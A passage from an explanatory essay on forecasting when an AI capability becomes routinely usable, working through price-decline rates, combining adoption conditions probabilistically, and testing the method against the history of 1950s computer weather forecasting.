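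(A log rate is already the logarithm of the yearly factor, so the last row is simply 4.61 ÷ 0.51.)

The choice of rate matters more than the exact starting price. If the true present cost is $100,000 instead of $50,000, the lag grows by only three months when the price falls 13-fold a year. Using the rate in the last row of the table instead of the first adds more than seven years.

**When the decline slows.** A constant rate is only an approximation. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached score falls by 66 percent a quarter at first and by 32 percent a quarter two years later. As yearly log rates, these are 4.32 and 1.54. If the rate drops in a straight line between them, the total fall after *t* years, in logarithms, is

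4.32*t* − 0.69*t*².

This reaches 4.61 after about 1.4 years. The slowing decline gives a shorter lag than the constant 13-fold rate because the decline is fastest when a capability is new.

The advantage disappears for larger falls. If the price keeps falling 4.7-fold a year after the second year, a 10,000-fold fall takes 4.2 years, compared with 3.6 years at a constant 13-fold a year. The advantage also shrinks if the capability is no longer new. For a capability already a year old, the next 100-fold fall takes about two and a half years.

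Prices also fall in steps. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), an article about Roodman's study, reports that costs on the FrontierMath benchmark changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A forecast made during the flat period would have overestimated the lag, and one made just after the drop might underestimate it.

**Why a rate per token may not apply.** The nine-year figure would be right for the consultancy only if the task always took the same number of tokens and its price followed that of the whole market. If the number of tokens changes, then

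log rate for the task = log rate for the price per token + log rate for the tokens per task.

Suppose the price per token falls at Zhu's rate of 0.51 and better models also cut the number of tokens needed by two-thirds each year, which adds 1.10. The total rate is 1.61, so the price of the task falls fivefold each year and the lag is 2.9 years instead of nine. But if the number of tokens doubles each year because the system checks its work more thoroughly, the total rate is 0.51 − 0.69, or −0.18, so the task gets more expensive and its price never reaches $500.

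Zhu warns that a rate fitted to such a short period "supports no forecast of later ones". The warning also applies to the faster estimates. Roodman's main data begin in 2023, so a forecast that runs more than three years ahead assumes the trend will last longer than anyone has measured it.

For a new capability, a price fall of 5- to 13-fold a year is a reasonable central range, and the per-token rates show how much slower the fall could be. The consultancy might therefore expect the price to reach $500 in about two years, with a 90 percent chance that it does so within four.

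### Date the other conditions and combine them

Most of the other conditions, such as reliable quality and access to the right records, have no trend to extrapolate. Some have an announced date, such as the end of a contract or the start of a new regulation. For the rest, the forecaster has to ask the people involved, then judge when the condition will be met and how likely it is never to be met.

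Two rules cover most cases.

- If people can work on the conditions at the same time, the capability becomes usable at the *latest* of their dates.
- If work on one condition can start only after another has been met, *add* the times.

Suppose the price takes two years to reach $500, quality takes two years to become good enough, and access to clients' code takes one year to get, all in parallel. The consultancy then wants to run the system beside its own programmers for a year before relying on it, so the capability becomes usable after 2 + 1 = 3 years.

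Using only the middle estimates this way gives too early a date. If two independent conditions each have an even chance of being met within two years, the chance that both are met by then is only 25 percent. A better method is to estimate the chance that each condition is met by a given year, then multiply those chances. The numbers in the first three rows of this table are invented.

| Condition met within | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 6 years |
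|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of $500 or less | 10% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 97% |
| Good enough after a quick check | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 94% |
| Clients give access to their code | 50% | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| All three, if independent | 1% | 20% | 47% | 68% | 90% |
| All three, if linked as closely as possible | 10% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 94% |

If the conditions are independent, there is an even chance that all three will be met within about 3.1 years. Adding the trial year brings the total to 4.1 years, over a year longer than the simple calculation gives.

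The conditions are probably not independent, since a better model can make fewer mistakes and also need fewer attempts. The last row shows the extreme case, in which the chance of meeting all three equals the chance of meeting the least likely one. The middle estimate is then three years, including the trial. The consultancy's true figure is probably between three and four years.

Sometimes the user can change the order. The consultancy could pay $5,000 each for a few interfaces and start its trial a year early, which would save most of the trial year. A forecaster should ask whether anyone has a reason to do this. A firm that expects a large advantage from being first may pay for an expensive trial, while one that only hopes to cut costs will probably wait.

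### State a range and what would change it

The consultancy could use these figures to say, "We expect to use the system routinely in three to four years, with about an 80 percent chance that it will take between two and seven." The range is wide but still useful to someone deciding whether to hire programmers on two-year contracts.

Checking how much each condition affects the estimate also helps. If the price fell to $500 tomorrow and nothing else changed, the middle estimate, assuming the conditions are independent, would drop only from 4.1 years to 3.4. The consultancy would therefore learn more from testing the quality on its own past projects than from refining its price forecast.

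The forecaster should write down in advance the prices they expect at certain dates. If the price falls 10-fold a year, the $50,000 task should cost $5,000 after one year. If it still costs $20,000, the price has fallen only 2.5-fold. At that rate, the remaining fall to $500 would take another four years, compared with 1.6 years at the original rate. Because prices fall in steps, one slow year is not enough reason to abandon the original rate. Averaging the logs of the two rates gives a fivefold yearly fall and a remaining lag of 2.3 years, a sensible compromise until more data arrive.

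### Testing the method on 1950

In the spring of 1950, the ENIAC group needed about 24 hours to compute a one-day forecast. A forecast that took six hours would have left most of the day to use it. American weather computers later became about 57 percent faster each year. At that rate,

lag = ln(24 ÷ 6) ÷ ln(1.57) = 1.39 ÷ 0.45 = 3.1 years,

so computing time alone would have put usable forecasts in 1953. The Princeton computer beat this estimate with its five-minute forecast in 1952, but the American forecasts had no useful skill until 1958.

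A forecaster who required the calculation to run in one hour would have estimated a wait of seven years and predicted 1957. That would have looked very accurate, but only because two errors cancelled out. The computation became fast enough much sooner than the trend predicted, and the trend left out everything else that everyday use required.

Among other things, it left out the reliability of the computers. On the joint unit's first machine, the IBM 701, a one-day forecast took 45 to 60 minutes. *The IBM 7090 Era in Numerical Weather Prediction (1959–1969)* puts the average time between memory failures at 30 minutes for the 701 and seven to nine hours for the IBM 704, which replaced it in 1957. If failures came at random, an hour-long run had about a 14 percent chance of finishing without a memory failure on the 701, and about an 88 percent chance on the 704. *The decade the forecast got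 good* (2026) describes Shuman sitting at the 701's console and restarting the forecast when the memory failed.

The models were a bigger problem. In a 1989 retrospective quoted in the same article, Shuman wrote that the unit soon discovered that "current models had very serious defects". Finding and fixing them took until 1958.

The rules for combining conditions help explain the rest of the error. The weather services needed five years, until 1955, to set up a unit with its own computer, and the unit then needed about three more to make its forecasts useful. Even someone who had guessed both lengths correctly would have predicted 1955 by treating them as parallel. Because the staff found many of the faults only through daily operation, the times have to be added, which gives 1958. (Tests on past weather might have allowed some overlap.)

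Nobody in 1950 could have known that the repairs would take three years. But the ENIAC test had known weaknesses, such as its hand-drawn starting maps and the lack of any comparison with human forecasters. These were reason enough not to predict 1953 with confidence, though not enough to predict 1958. The Thanksgiving storm would probably have made predictions of the date worse, by suggesting that models with several layers had solved the quality problem.

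This is a weak test of the method, because the list of conditions comes partly from the same history. The quick adoption of machine-learned weather forecasts also fits, but it comes from the same field. A proper test would apply the method to many AI capabilities and record the forecasts before anyone knew the results.

### Where the comparison with weather breaks down

Each country had one or a few public weather services that could adopt computer forecasts, whereas an AI company can sell to thousands of firms. If each of 100 firms independently has a 2 percent chance of adopting a system this year, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. The first routine use of an AI capability should therefore come earlier than the weather case suggests, but widespread use may come later because it depends on many separate decisions instead of a few.

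The physics of the atmosphere doesn't change, and meteorologists learn within a day whether a one-day forecast was right. The American unit could learn from about 730 forecasts a year. An accounting firm has one main filing season a year, the tax rules may change before the next one, and some mistakes surface only in an audit years later. AI forecasters should estimate a later date for work like this. They should estimate an earlier one where a program can check the result in seconds, as with much computer code, because developers then get far more feedback than meteorologists ever did.

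Weather services had to wait for public money to buy faster machines, while AI companies can raise money from investors much more quickly. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Faster funding should make the forecast dates for cost and capacity earlier. Relying on investors also widens the range of those dates, because investors can withdraw their money faster than a government closes its weather service, and companies that now sell below cost would then have to raise their prices.

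**AI that speeds its own improvement.** A better AI model may help engineers make the next one cheaper, whereas a better weather forecast did not help anyone build a faster computer. This difference moves the estimate *earlier*, though how much earlier is uncertain. *InferenceBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can make other models run faster, in two-hour attempts on a single advanced chip. Twelve attempts cost between about $70 and $1,650, so a company could afford to run a great many. But the paper describes agents that get standard software working and then tune it only superficially. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye wrote for Epoch AI that AI could not yet automate AI research.

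The measured price trends already include any speed-up from AI so far, so a forecaster should add only further speed-up. If AI doubled the log rate of decline, the consultancy's cost lag would fall from 1.8 years to 0.9. The overall delay would fall by less, unless the same improvements also made the system more reliable. Faster AI research would do little to make clients more willing to share their code.

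### Common mistakes

Forecasting from the fastest trend on any benchmark is a tempting mistake. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, the fitted trend has the cost of a completed step halving every 23 days. At that rate, Denain's task would cost $500 in five months and less than a dollar within a year. But the trend covers only about two months of model releases, which is too short a period to justify extending it that far.

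The choice of fitting method alone can greatly change the estimated rate of a fast trend. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* fits the results of one coding benchmark in three ways and gets halving times of about 2.4, 1.4 and 1.0 months, which correspond to yearly cost falls of about 31-fold, 365-fold and 3,200-fold. An average over several benchmarks and several years is a much safer guide. The steepest of many trends usually overstates the true rate because it is steep partly by chance.

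Another mistake is to confuse the cost of a fixed level of performance with the cost of frontier performance, or with what people spend. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the average price users paid per token fell only 17 percent a year, while the price of constant quality fell 71 percent. The average fell more slowly largely because users moved to better models as the price of quality dropped. A forecaster who used the 17 percent figure would expect a 100-fold fall in cost to take 25 years.

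The same study found that the list prices of existing models did not fall, so a user has to switch models to save money. A firm that spends months testing one model and then keeps it will continue to pay roughly the original price. If each switch requires another round of testing, the forecast should include that cost and delay.

People also often treat a technology's first release as general use. Numerical weather prediction officially started in 1954, four years before the American forecasts were useful. General use of AI was still growing quickly almost four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that near-daily use had more than doubled.

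The three-to-four-year estimate is for one consultancy that is already interested in the system. To estimate when the capability will be widespread, the forecaster has to repeat the calculation for a typical firm, which may have worse records, more cautious clients and nobody whose job is to try new tools. If that firm starts its trial two years later and the trial takes two years instead of one, the firm will begin to rely on the system six to seven years from now, even though both firms pay the same price.
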